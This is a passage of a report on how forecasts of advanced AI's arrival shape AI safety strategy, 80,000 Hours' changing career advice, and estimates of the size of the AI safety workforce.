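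Other kinds of work gain from an early start. Ord's examples were choosing a better direction for the field, improving one's own skills, and recruiting. He suggested that an hour spent building a movement early could produce a hundred hours of work later. Poor foresight also does less harm to people who build up money, influence or general skills, because they can decide later where to use them.

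Ord gave this advice in 2014, when a survey of experts put the median date for roughly human-level AI at 2040. He recommended about a decade of mostly preparatory work, with more research on specific risks in the decades after that. That first decade ended in 2024, so someone who accepts all of his reasoning could conclude that it is time for direct work, especially since his own median for transformative AI is now 2038.

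The argument from compounding still applies to longer timelines. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community, which supplies many of the field's workers and funders, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, it would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. But a movement can lose its money, its values or its members' interest, so nobody can count on this growth.

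Many people in AI safety are also early in their careers. Delaney points out that they will be more senior, and so more influential, if advanced AI arrives later. He adds that political work may have better prospects under a later government if the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen to arguments for AI safety rules.

Some projects need years because each step depends on the one before. Ord compares this to building a skyscraper, where builders can't start on a floor until they have finished the structure below it. Research may work the same way, so a thousand people might not be able to do in one year what a hundred could do in ten. Ord was least sure about this factor. The business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most, which would be a weak reason to start now on a problem that might arise in 2045.

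### How dangerous early arrival is

Two people who agree on the timeline and on how quickly the field will grow can still plan for different arrival dates because they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Delaney describes how this disagreement can favor either early or late scenarios. If someone thinks a catastrophe is unlikely overall, most of the remaining danger probably lies in unusually early arrival, when nobody is ready. The typical catastrophe might then happen around the 20th percentile of their timeline, so they should concentrate on early scenarios. But someone who thinks a catastrophe is very likely may see little hope of preventing one if AI comes early, so they should work on scenarios where it comes late enough for safety work to succeed.

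Both arguments assume that effort helps most when the outcome is most uncertain. Suppose a project improves the odds of avoiding catastrophe by a tenth. If the chance of avoiding it is 50%, the project raises that chance by about 2.4 percentage points. If the chance is 5% or 95%, the project adds less than half a point. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 50% with early arrival and 5% with late arrival would get about five times as much from working on the early case. Someone who puts it at 95% with early arrival and 50% with late arrival would get about five times as much from working on the late case.

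Ryan Greenblatt holds that early arrival is riskier and that, for most kinds of work, riskier scenarios offer more leverage. He says the claim about leverage depends on his views about the level of risk. It holds at 50% risk but would fail at 95%.

### Forethought's three scenarios

Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor examined leverage in more detail in Forethought's January 2026 note. They compared three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and set aside how likely each date is.

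- **2027:** A leading US company gets there first, in a world much like today's. Progress then speeds up sharply, mostly through better software, and no binding international agreement is in place. The safety community has plenty of money but too little time to spend most of it well.
- **2035:** The US probably still leads, though China may have overtaken it, and other companies or a government project may have replaced today's leaders. Governments and businesses have had a decade to get used to AI at today's level or above.
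- **2045:** China and the US are about equally likely to lead. Progress after automation is probably slower, which might give people time to use large amounts of human-level AI labour on safety.

MacAskill and Taylor argue that people who want to prevent an AI takeover should consider how good the future would be if they succeeded. Preventing a takeover achieves less if a small group then seizes power, or if a war destroys much of civilisation. The value of the work is therefore the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the value of a future without a takeover.

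To estimate that value, they assume that almost all of it comes from the chance of a near-best future. They then estimate the chance of avoiding each of four obstacles to such a future. Each cell of this table gives Taylor's figure first and MacAskill's second. Each chance is conditional on humanity having avoided a takeover and the obstacles in the rows above.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
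| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe, such as a pandemic or great-power war | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough power goes to people with good enough values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| People think their values through and cooperate well enough to act on them | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
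| All four multiplied together | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.042 |

Taylor derives the first figure, for 2027, from two scenarios. Taylor gives the US an 85% chance of gaining a decisive lead over every other country, with a 22% risk of a coup if that happens. China gets a 10% chance of such a lead, with about a 50% risk that a tiny group ends up in control if that happens. The combined risk is about 24%, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding this outcome.

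The two authors disagree greatly about how good the future will be. MacAskill's totals are about a quarter of Taylor's, mainly because he is much more pessimistic about whether people with good enough values will hold power. But this hardly affects the comparison between dates, because his pessimism lowers all three totals by similar proportions. Both find the future worth more under the 2035 scenario than under the 2027 one, by about 30% on Taylor's figures and about 50% on MacAskill's. They also rate 2035 well above 2045, largely because they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence if AI comes late. (For 2045 the note gives totals of 0.14 and 0.043, slightly different from what its inputs produce.)

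All these inputs are judgements. Taylor calls the figures in three of the four rows "illegible guesses", and most of the advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes from the two rows about values and cooperation. On the first two rows alone, the 2035 future would be only about 4–6% better. The authors initially expected the future to be better on longer timelines, and they say 2027 might have come out best if they had made the estimates on another day. They consider the numbers less important than the general point that the calculation should include the value of the future.

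### Why the advice depends on the work

On these estimates, someone who could lower takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would have more leverage in the 2027 scenario only if they could lower it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points there. If they also thought the 2035 scenario was twice as likely, they would need to lower the risk by about 2.6 to 3 points in the 2027 scenario to prefer planning for it.

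MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately pass the first test. If AI comes soon, the field will be short of people who already understand the problems, because nobody will have time to train more. They wrote this when the 2027 scenario was almost two years away. By December 2026 it was about one year away, so fewer people could become useful in time, but people who were already useful had even less competition.

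The paper recommends that funders plan for dates closer to 2035. New organisations take time to build, and it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively by the end of 2027. If the transition is slower, funders might also be able to hire AI workers for safety projects on a far larger scale than they could hire people.

A third answer applies to work on other goals, such as preventing coups that use AI or improving how societies reason and debate. This work has lasting value only if AI doesn't take over, and MacAskill and Taylor think the chance of avoiding a takeover is higher on longer timelines. If that chance were 60% for 2027 and 80% for 2045, the same improvement to society would be a third more valuable in the later scenario. MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend planning for dates like 2045 here, though they are unsure whether people could achieve as much in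 that scenario. People might understand the problems better by then, but a government project, particularly one in China, might be much harder for today's safety community to influence.

### Ord's case for longer projects and Greenblatt's reply

The reasoning in Ord's book example, where there is a one-in-five chance that AI arrives first, also applies to other slow projects, such as founding a research field or rising through a government department. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines.

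He also expects the world to look very different if advanced AI takes until 2035. Other companies may lead, China may make its own advanced chips, and unemployment may have turned voters against AI. In the interview with Wiblin, he cites a European alternative to American AI, which would be pointless to build if AI were two years away but might be the most important project if it were ten. People who take late arrival seriously should therefore be more willing to try ideas that can't work in today's politics, and less willing to compromise their principles to please whoever is in charge now.

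In a 2026 reply to Ord, Greenblatt agreed with the apparent thesis and many of the details but argued that most people should still focus on short timelines. He gave about a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. He thought early scenarios offered more leverage, partly because people think more clearly about concrete, nearby situations. He also expected early-focused work to remain useful and do little harm if AI took longer, and thought that work for late arrival would transfer less well to early arrival.

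They agree that nobody knows when AI will arrive, and in the interview with Wiblin, Ord grants that early-focused work is more concrete and more neglected. They disagree mostly about how likely early arrival is and how much extra weight it deserves. Suppose direct work is worth 1 unit if AI takes more than five years and 3 units if it comes sooner, which is the weight Levin used, while a longer project is worth nothing if AI comes within five years. If the chance of early arrival is one in five, direct work has an expected value of 1.4 units, and the longer project must be worth 1.75 units in the case where AI takes more than five years to match it. If the chance is one in two, those figures rise to 2 and 4 units.

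So a project that would do ten times as much good as direct work is the better choice on either forecast. A project that would do two or three times as much good is better than direct work with Ord's probability but worse with Greenblatt's. The two forecasts may be somewhat closer than they look, because Greenblatt's 50% is for the automation of AI research, while Ord is forecasting transformative AI, which could come later. The choice of forecast would also matter less if part of a book or a new organisation was useful before it was finished.

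Another disagreement is about which goals matter. The counterargument Greenblatt takes most seriously is that much of the field should work on making the future better, beyond preventing disaster, and that this work has more leverage if AI comes late. He currently accepts neither claim but says he is very uncertain. If he came to accept both, he would move closer to Forethought's advice for work on other goals.

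The right choice also depends on what others are working on. Ord thinks the people already working on AI risk are hedging strongly against early arrival and may even be betting on it. If so, early scenarios are less neglected than they seem, and an extra person might do more good by preparing for later ones. Another reply to Ord disputed this on the grounds that people researching problems other than alignment rarely consider how anyone would solve them if AI came soon. Levin suspects in *Timelines to what?* that the field's current balance is close to what his own weights imply. None of them had figures for how much work goes towards each date, and Delaney suggests that someone should collect them.

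### Choosing a date by seniority and position

Delaney thinks the reasons for focusing on early arrival are slightly stronger overall, but he still advises people with the same forecast to specialise by seniority and position. US government policy matters for nearly every arrival date, while policy work in China or in middle-sized countries matters more if advanced AI arrives later.

The same division of labour makes sense for governments. Ord compares AI to a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten years. The town below needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and it should start work on lava defences that will take years to build. One team can write the plan while another builds the defences, and neither has to decide which date is more likely.

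Levin thinks research aimed specifically at late arrival has two disadvantages: more people will be working on the problem by then, and the researcher has to guess what AI will look like. A newcomer who prepares by getting a master's degree faces only the first, because they can see how AI develops before deciding how to use the degree.

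## How career advice changed as forecasts shortened

Many people first encounter these questions through 80,000 Hours, the career-advice nonprofit that Todd cofounded. According to its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 59% of respondents to the 2024 survey of the effective altruism community named it as important in getting them involved, more than named anything else. Its staff have also published dated accounts of their mistakes, which show roughly when forecasts began to change their advice. 80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but the earliest clear case where it explained a change by saying AI would arrive sooner is from 2023.

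### From consulting to "something useful"

The 80,000 Hours career guide was first published in 2015. In older versions, 80,000 Hours advised readers to focus on transferable career capital (skills, credentials and contacts that help in almost any job) and recommended consulting as a way to get it, according to its *What you should know about our updated career guide* (2023). This advice suits people who have decades to work and haven't chosen a problem yet. People who expect AGI within ten years benefit much less from it, so shorter timelines would have been a natural reason to drop it.

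In December 2017, 80,000 Hours started to back away from its advice to build general career capital, mostly for reasons other than shorter forecasts. In *Our mistakes*, staff wrote that the guide had led committed readers towards consulting, software engineering and tech start-ups, which were rarely the best start for people focused on the organisation's top problems. They thought most of these readers should have gone straight into work on those problems, or perhaps to graduate school. They added that specialised career capital is usually more useful to people who already know which problem they want to work on, and that people can build it in jobs that do good immediately.

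They also wrote in the 2017 review that discount rates on talent were high in some of these careers and seemed to have risen. A high discount rate means that an organisation values a worker now much more than the same worker in a few years, which makes preparation less attractive. Short timelines could cause a high rate, but so could a staff shortage, and the review doesn't mention timelines. A year later, staff warned readers not to rely on the discount rates in their survey of employers.

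Todd later gave further reasons for his doubts about consulting. 80,000 Hours had become more confident about which problems mattered most, so flexibility was worth less. It had also seen how more careers turned out, and corporate jobs hadn't sped up people's progress as much as it expected. Its advice moved towards direct work even though, Todd wrote, it had become less sure about urgency than it had been several years earlier.

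The corrections were slow to reach readers. At the end of 2018, the old article on career capital still misrepresented the organisation's views. Staff had only just added a warning at the top, and thought they should have done so a year earlier. The organisation had hundreds of old pages to maintain and the equivalent of two full-time people producing content, one of whom worked on the podcast. One critic complained that the site's career quiz recommended the British civil service whatever answers they gave.

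Advice on AI research changed in the same period. In early 2018, senior people in AI safety told 80,000 Hours that a future researcher should be able to get into one of the world's top three or so PhD programmes in machine learning. By the end of the year, 80,000 Hours told readers that being able to get into a top-ten programme would be enough, though it was still uncertain. Some people it had advised in 2017 were following an older recommendation. The change corrected an estimate of how much ability the work requires, and forecasts were not a stated reason for it.

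*The career and the community* (2019) objected to the move towards specialised skills. It argued that people often become influential because of their career capital as a whole, and that telling them the field lacks particular skills could mislead them. This dispute began before forecasts shortened sharply after 2020, and it would exist even if everyone agreed on when advanced AI would arrive.

In 2023, 80,000 Hours published a new edition of its career guide, which was mainly for people aged 18 to 24. The new edition replaced the goal of building transferable career capital with getting good at something useful. It dropped the claim that failing to build such capital was a mistake, and it added a section on which skills AI is likely to automate.

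### Advice about AI before 2025

The emphasis on AI rose and fell before forecasts shortened. Between about 2017 and 2019, 80,000 Hours gave its keenest readers the impression that it cared about little besides AI. According to its November 2020 review, a staff member polled several of these readers early that year and compared their answers with those of colleagues. The readers thought the organisation valued AI careers, relative to its other long-term priorities, two to five times as highly as staff did. They also thought it wanted about twice as much of the community's labour to go into AI as staff did.

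Staff responded by publishing broader lists of problems and careers, and a podcast episode with a critic of the community's focus on AI. They decided against announcing that most people in effective altruism shouldn't work on AI, because a similar post about earning money to donate had influenced readers far more than they intended. By July 2022 they suspected that their recent content understated how important they thought AI was. 80,000 Hours had toned down its emphasis on AI in the same year that Cotra's median forecast was 2050, and was still correcting for this two years later, when many forecasts had already moved to much earlier dates.

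In 2023, 80,000 Hours restarted its headhunting service, which gives employers lists of promising candidates. It had paused the service in January 2021 because early data suggested that advising was more cost-effective. By 2023, staff knew more potential candidates and saw more jobs to fill. They also thought transformative AI was more likely to come soon, which 80,000 Hours said made programmes with earlier impact more appealing. Headhunting can fill a vacancy within a year, sooner than advice to a first-year student, which may take five years to have any effect.

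### The 2025 decision to focus on AGI

In early 2025, 80,000 Hours as a whole made a similar change. It announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that its new work would go towards helping people make the transition to AGI go well. The first reason it gave was that staff thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. They also believed that people could influence AGI most before governments and companies had settled on laws and norms, and that 80,000 Hours could help more people do so.

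In the original version of the announcement, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, 80,000 Hours said it expected to publish no new articles unrelated to AGI for the foreseeable future and would do little or no research on careers in other areas. Old articles would stay online but become less prominent. Staff would choose topics by how much the work helped AI go better, so an article on engineered pandemics could still qualify.

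The podcast changed the most. According to a reply under 80,000 Hours' announcement, about 12 of the podcast's 38 main episodes in 2024 had focused on AI, and staff tentatively planned to raise the share to about 80% over the following two years. The job board kept listing jobs outside AI, but staff would spend less time looking for vacancies in global health, animal welfare and climate. Advising changed less, because advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI. By mid-2025 they had become more selective about applicants, which cut the number of calls by about 20%, and had begun approaching talented people who might contribute to AI safety soon.

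80,000 Hours called the decision a bet that might fail. It acknowledged that other problems would become more neglected, and suggested that somebody else start a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security. It also advised readers to check whether their own plans matched their timelines, but said that some people who want to do as much good as possible should still work on other problems.

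### The lost entry point

The most common objection was that 80,000 Hours had been a starting point for people with a general wish to do good. One critic cited a community survey in which about 30% of respondents said they wouldn't have got involved if effective altruism hadn't focused on their top cause, which for most of them wasn't existential risk. An organiser at the University of Chicago had been sending students to 80,000 Hours for advice at the end of an introductory course, and expected to stop. The organisers had already felt uneasy about presenting it as a source of general advice, knowing how much it leaned towards AI.

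Fewer such readers could eventually mean fewer people in AI safety. The man who had managed the French translation of the career guide wrote that he found effective altruism while looking for general advice, and would have skipped a site about AI. He later came to see existential risk as a top priority, gave the largest part of his donations to AI work, and expected his fundraising organisation to pay for several AI jobs. This is only one case, but the route he describes takes years, so an organisation that expects AGI by 2030 has reason to value it less.

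Arden Koehler, who runs the website, agreed that the audience might shrink. She thought this was worth it because careers differ so much in impact that persuading fewer people to work on the right problem could do more good. She also hoped to attract older people who respond to urgency. Chana Messinger, the head of video, expected the change to reduce the number of newcomers to effective altruism but supported it anyway. One commenter thought students were better off, since an adviser with strong views about where its advice leads should state them openly.

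Several people asked why 80,000 Hours didn't create a separate organisation for AI and keep the old one. Koehler answered that this would take a lot of time and work when staff felt they had little time, and that a new website would have to build its own audience. Another staff member said that a second site was still possible, but that they would have to fix the existing one anyway because it didn't convey how urgent they thought AI was.

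80,000 Hours' audience did grow at first. By mid-2025, people had spent more than twice as many hours on its content that year as in all of 2024, mostly because of video. A 34-minute film about *AI 2027* had 5.1 million views. But staff noted that YouTube viewers may be less engaged than the rest of their audience, and visits to the website fell late in the year. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* attributed the fall mainly to cuts in marketing. These figures don't show whether the students from Chicago found advice elsewhere.

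Koehler also answered a related criticism, that 80,000 Hours was treating the question of how to do the most good as settled. Koehler said that people and organisations trying to do good have always had to choose an intermediate goal. That is true, but an adviser that stops researching other careers will be slower to notice if it chose the wrong one.

### Betting on one forecast

Other objections concerned the evidence for AGI by 2030. 80,000 Hours had cited forecasts on a Metaculus question, and a commenter pointed out that an AI system could meet the question's criteria by passing some tests of coding and knowledge, assembling a complicated model car and imitating a person in conversation. It wouldn't have to carry out a project lasting weeks or learn a new job as fast as a human. Niel Bowerman, the chief executive, agreed that the question was a mediocre proxy. He said staff had included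 it to show how far forecasts had moved, and that they mainly used a Google DeepMind definition of AGI internally.

Another critic preferred a 2022 forecasting tournament whose results made transformative outcomes look unlikely in the near future. A staff member replied that the Metaculus median had moved from about 2057 to 2030 since the tournament, and that more than 1,500 people had forecast on Metaculus, compared with about 30 expert forecasters in the tournament. The change in the median is the stronger point, because a large crowd answering a question with loose criteria can still be wrong about AGI in the sense that matters for careers.

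One commenter accepted that 80,000 Hours might need an emergency focus on AI but wanted it to commit in advance to conditions for ending that focus. For example, it could promise to return to a broader approach if yearly investment in AI fell below a stated sum, or if models had not met a stated benchmark by 2030. In its announcement, 80,000 Hours had said only that staff would identify signs that the plan was going wrong, and that the threshold for changing course would be reasonably high.

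The proposal was sensible, and forecasts over the next year showed the advantage of using events in the world as the trigger. Between the announcement and July 2026, the Metaculus forecast for general AI moved from 2030 to 2033 and back. An organisation that tied its strategy to the forecast might have changed direction and then reversed within months. The writer of 80,000 Hours' new AI guide also warned in a forum comment against adjusting plans to timelines from month to month.

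80,000 Hours changed its own forecast. After January 2026, it edited the announcement to refer to AGI "within the next decade" instead of by 2030. A footnote explains that staff now thought AGI more likely to arrive in 2030–2035 than before 2030, but gave neither period more than a 50% chance. Keeping the same strategy was consistent with the new forecast, since the case for focusing on AI doesn't depend on a five-year difference, but an organisation that had become attached to its strategy would also have kept it. A published threshold for changing strategy would let outsiders distinguish between these explanations.

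Koehler conceded that slow AI progress would probably damage 80,000 Hours' reputation, though it would be better for the world. A commenter replied that critics should also count the credit the organisation would get if it turned out to be right.

Some people thought the organisation hadn't gone far enough. One critic argued that nobody has a credible plan for making AGI go well, so advisers should push for a halt to its development and stop sending young people to AI companies. Staff replied that they were less pessimistic. They said that working out how a long pause could happen would fit within the new strategy, but they doubted governments and companies would agree to one.

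### Todd's three scenarios

By May 2026, 80,000 Hours was telling readers to plan for several possible AGI arrival dates. Penguin Random House published a new edition of the guide that month, with two new chapters on AI. In his interview with Qureshi, Todd described three scenarios for when AI might outperform people at most tasks. In the earliest, AGI arrives by 2029. In the latest, progress stalls and AGI takes decades. The third falls between them.

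Todd took the early scenario seriously because of conversations in the San Francisco Bay Area in February. Forecasters with good track records told him there was about a 10% chance that AI would begin to automate AI research that year, which shocked him. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, had put the chance of this by the end of 2028 at 60%, and Todd thought many people at the leading companies agreed.

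Even if both accept Clark's forecast, a new graduate and a senior official should make different plans. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI takes over this work at the end of 2028 and a 40% chance that it does so at the end of 2038, a date invented for this example. A graduate who starts work at the beginning of 2027 and has one unit of impact a year can expect two units by the end of 2028 plus 40% of the next ten, or six in all. If they study for the first two years instead, they can expect only 40% of ten years' work, or four units, so the study has to raise their yearly impact by half to break even.

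An official who will retire at the end of 2030, also starting from one unit a year, can expect 2.8 units if they carry on working, but only 0.8 if they spend the first two years studying. To make up the difference, studying would have to make them three and a half times as effective, which is hard to imagine for someone who already has access to decision-makers. For the graduate, a 50% gain is quite plausible. The AI guide even suggested that people could get about ten times more leverage by investing in career capital or in building organisations and movements, and that many should therefore prepare for the 2030s despite the risk of being too late.

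But Todd thought that many people could start much sooner than they assume. He said people without a background in AI could move into operations, communications or policy work within a couple of months. He suggested that they read a short list of essential articles, take an introductory course, and ask organisations what would make them the best candidate in three months' time. He then suggested applying widely and producing a piece of work to show employers. Matt Beard, an adviser at 80,000 Hours, wrote a guide to doing all this in three months.

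The newer advice shortens preparation from the years recommended in the original career guide to months. It also gives more weight to some of the experience that 80,000 Hours had played down for years. Employers told the organisation they badly needed people who could manage staff, hire and keep accounts. Todd thought anyone who had worked in business might have those skills, so a reader who went into consulting despite the 2017 correction could now be a good candidate.

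Todd's advice on which skills to build depends on how far automation goes. He expects that automating part of a job will often raise its pay at first, because the worker gets more done. His example is radiologists, who spend only about a third of their time analysing images. If AI did all the image analysis, they could handle at most 50% more patients. Todd puts the actual gain at 20–30%, and people would still be needed for the other work. He recommends skills that AI finds hard or that make AI more useful, such as managing people and judging messy situations. He wouldn't tell a student who could become a consultant to train as a plumber, because plumbers' pay would have to rise a lot to match consultants' pay.

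In *Career capital*, published the same month, Todd (2026) still told readers to invest in skills, connections and credentials, and to avoid wasting years. 80,000 Hours therefore kept recommending career capital after forecasts shortened, but now expects people to build it faster and with a purpose in mind.

Other advisers emphasize different things. Ord wants more people to take on projects that need five or ten years, and Kidd told newcomers not to abandon their training the moment they came to expect AGI soon. Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers advise on other problems. While he was an adviser at 80,000 Hours, Lawsen discussed on its podcast the mistake of simply doing whatever comes first in its rankings. He saw this mistake as a drawback of publishing ranked lists.

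### What the advice achieves

80,000 Hours reaches more people than it used to. These figures come from its own review, which staff say is framed more positively than a longer one would have been.

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to the website | 3.5 million | 4.6 million | 6.6 million |
| Newsletter subscribers at the end of the year | 179,337 | 279,037 | 562,535 |
| Applications for advising | 909 | 5,663 | 9,444 |
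| Advising calls | 284 | 1,423 | 1,317 |
| Clicks on job vacancies | 146,532 | 431,602 | 961,519 |

Shorter timelines don't explain the timing of this growth well. Applications rose most in 2022, from 2,193 to 5,663, in a year when 80,000 Hours increased its marketing. OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of that year. Applications then grew more slowly, by 40% in 2023 and 19% in 2024, while forecasts were shortening and AI was constantly in the news. The number of calls depends mostly on how many advisers there are.

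The effects of this advice on careers are harder to establish. Over 3,000 people have told 80,000 Hours that they moved to higher-impact careers because of its advice. They may be right about their motives, but they are also guessing what they would have done without it. Many had friends in effective altruism, read other sites or used the latest AI models, and any of these could have led them to the same job.

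In 2019, Cotra was studying 80,000 Hours' results for the funder now called Coefficient Giving. She asked some of the people behind the most valuable career changes 80,000 Hours had reported, in more detail than before, what would have happened without the organisation. Some gave it much less credit than its own evaluation had. 80,000 Hours reported her estimate that the evaluation had overstated its impact on these changes by a factor of two. When staff reviewed its top cases, five no longer met the standard. 80,000 Hours called the overstatement its most important mistake of the year and began asking people about other influences.

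The factor of two can't be applied directly to the 3,000 changes, because Cotra was estimating the value of a few outstanding cases. Many people who change careers never report it, and newsletter subscribers are much more likely to fill in the survey, so the total may be too low even while 80,000 Hours gets too much credit for each change.

Intentions are even weaker evidence. High Impact Professionals, which helps experienced workers change careers, removed some transitions from its published total because they never happened. Animal Advocacy Careers knew of only eight career changes from its advising in 2024, though it considered them valuable. Advice can also do harm. Before 2019, an adviser at 80,000 Hours was too relaxed about the risks of some biology research. The person they advised published work to advance their career, and later feared it could help others develop dangerous technology.

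Hiring records avoid some of these problems because they show whether someone got a job. 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who found jobs or other opportunities through its job board in 2024, about one for every 6,800 clicks, and thought the true number might be up to three times higher. The *Half-year update* reports that a later survey of 91 organisations revealed around 181 more placements. The 45 organisations that gave usable answers found about a fifth of their top candidates through the board, though they also received more weak applications than in 2024. But good candidates who saw a job on the board might soon have found it elsewhere.

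The best evidence of a real effect comes from headhunting. The numbers are small, but they don't depend on people's memories of why they changed their minds. 80,000 Hours ran 491 searches after restarting its headhunting service, and knew of 24 people whose hiring the searches had influenced, about one for every 20 searches. In 15 of these cases, the person hadn't applied by another route and the employer wasn't already considering them.

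No published figures distinguish people who changed careers because 80,000 Hours convinced them that advanced AI would arrive sooner from people who came to 80,000 Hours because they already expected it soon. In 2024, 80,000 Hours held about one advising call for every seven applications, so it could learn more by comparing applicants it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected and seeing how many in each group were working in AI safety two years later.

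## Who enters AI safety and how the workforce has grown

A shorter timeline can bring someone into AI safety or keep them out, depending on how long they think they need to become useful. A 25-year-old who expects AGI in 2090 can reasonably leave the problem to later generations. If their forecast moves to 2045, AGI would arrive in the middle of their career, and they have time to prepare. If it moves to 2028, they may decide that they couldn't learn enough in time to help.

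### Stories of people who joined

Asya, who makes grants at Coefficient Giving for recruiting and training, collected accounts from people in the field in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. In several, people mention when they expected advanced AI to arrive. Adam Kaufman, now at Redwood Research, had long thought superintelligence would be frightening but assumed nobody would build it in his lifetime. At Harvard he joined an AI safety reading group, made most of his close friends there, and came to see the problem as urgent while language models kept improving. Ryan Kidd, who proposed planning around three dates, had read about the subject at school but didn't expect AGI soon until about 2020, when he came across the idea again through effective altruism.

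Max Nadeau, who now makes grants at Coefficient Giving, decided in high school that human-level AI would come during his lifetime and that it was important for it to go well, but he didn't know that anyone worked on this. He entered the field only after people he met at college introduced him to others, who invited him to a retreat. There he got an offer to help teach a programming course, with three weeks to learn the material.

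These accounts suggest that a forecast can make people receptive to working on AI safety, and that they then find jobs through friends and invitations. But Asya chose people whose work seemed valuable, and the AI model Claude drafted the summaries. Everyone included had entered the field, so we can't tell from these accounts how many people a short timeline discouraged.

The argument for staying out appears in the comments on LessWrong's copy of *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. One commenter expected AI to outperform top experts by 2028, and guessed that about half of the people who started in the next year would never catch up with AI systems at research. The commenter would already give less priority to recruiting beginners. Others replied that much of the field's impact comes from work other than research, such as explaining the risks to policymakers, and the first commenter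 agreed that the argument applied much less to that work. Another commenter, like one of Kidd's, replied that newcomers can often be useful within a year, so the argument mainly affects programmes for high-school students. If that is right, a forecast of 2028 should have deterred few adults in 2026, provided they could find someone to train them.

### What surveys of entrants asked

In 2023, Coefficient Giving surveyed 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. It asked them, without suggesting answers, to name the four most important influences on their careers. Asya reports that 25% named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours, 12% named effective altruism conferences, and 11% named the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of work on AI risk. Sixty percent named at least one project that Asya's team was funding. The reported results don't include a response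 rate, and the team ran the survey partly to evaluate its own grants.

The published list of common answers doesn't include the expected arrival of advanced AI, but this is weak evidence that this expectation had no effect. People asked what influenced them tend to name a person, a book or an organisation. A student who joined a university group because they expected AGI soon would probably name the group.

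Other surveys have focused on what keeps people out of AI safety, and *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* brings several together. In early 2021 the charity AI Safety Support asked people interested in the field why they weren't working in it. On one question, answered by 89 people in industry and 31 academics, the academics were less worried about funding. The charity advertised the survey as widely as it could, so there is no meaningful response rate, and an organiser estimated that half the respondents came from the audience of one YouTuber, Rob Miles. Separately, the researcher Vael Gates interviewed close to 100 AI researchers and found that only 39% had heard of AI alignment, so a forecast that advanced AI would arrive sooner could hardly have drawn the others into the field.

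In a later survey of 37 people in Australia and New Zealand, *2/3 Aussie and NZ AI Safety folk often or sometimes feel*, the top barriers were a lack of well-paid local jobs and a lack of mentorship. Twenty respondents hoped to work in AI safety and 17 already did.

Surveys of AI researchers in general also suggest that expecting human-level AI soon and worrying about it are partly separate. In the 2022 data, researchers with up to five years' experience rated the risks higher than more experienced researchers did. But *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which covers the 2023 survey, found that time in the field had no significant effect on when researchers expected human-level AI. If that was also true in 2022, the less experienced researchers' greater worry wasn't due to expecting it sooner.

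None of these surveys isolates the effect of timelines on entry. Surveys could include a question on whether people would have applied if they had expected AGI 20 years later than they did. The MATS fellowship has already asked its alumni a similar question, whether they would have taken part for less money, and 30% said they would have done so without a stipend.

### Counting the workforce

The most detailed count of the field, from September 2025, found about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs, where one FTE is one person's full-time work), with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same person had counted about 400 in 2022, including 300 in technical work. Taken at face value, the totals imply 40% annual growth, with technical work doubling and non-technical work growing fivefold over the period.

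The analyst behind the 2025 count used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites. The analyst estimated how many safety staff each organisation had from its team page, LinkedIn and its publications, and the final figure was an intuitive guess. The lists contained about 70 technical organisations and between 45 and 50 non-technical ones.

Some of the apparent growth comes from better searching. The 2025 lists include organisations that the 2022 count missed, so the field was probably larger than 400 in 2022 and has grown more slowly than 40% a year. The count's year-by-year curve is even less reliable, because it uses each organisation's 2025 staff number for every year since it opened. Google DeepMind, for example, appears with 30 technical safety staff in 2010, the year it was founded.

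The lists are more useful for showing where people worked in 2025. About 40% of the FTEs were at organisations that opened in 2023 or later, and the share was almost the same for technical and non-technical work. Nearly a third of the people at these new organisations worked for three public bodies: the UK's AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A substantial part of the recent growth therefore came from governments creating jobs.

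### People the count misses

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that the method measures employment at AI safety organisations, and so misses many academics who do the same work elsewhere. Even for that centre, the list gave 10 FTEs, while the researcher estimated 18. The list also overcounted in places. It gave 25 FTEs to a Cambridge centre that studies many questions about AI, but someone who worked there thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

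The analyst had long suspected that universities were being undercounted, and wrote in a comment under *What happened to the "only 400 people work in AI safety"* that academic work had probably grown faster than the new organisations. Publication records support this. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), the number of safety papers at major academic venues rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) found 20,690 authors on 6,442 papers about AI safety or AI ethics, and classed 45% of the papers as purely about safety. These numbers can't be converted into full-time equivalents, because a student who helped with one experiment and someone who has worked on nothing else for ten years each count as one author.

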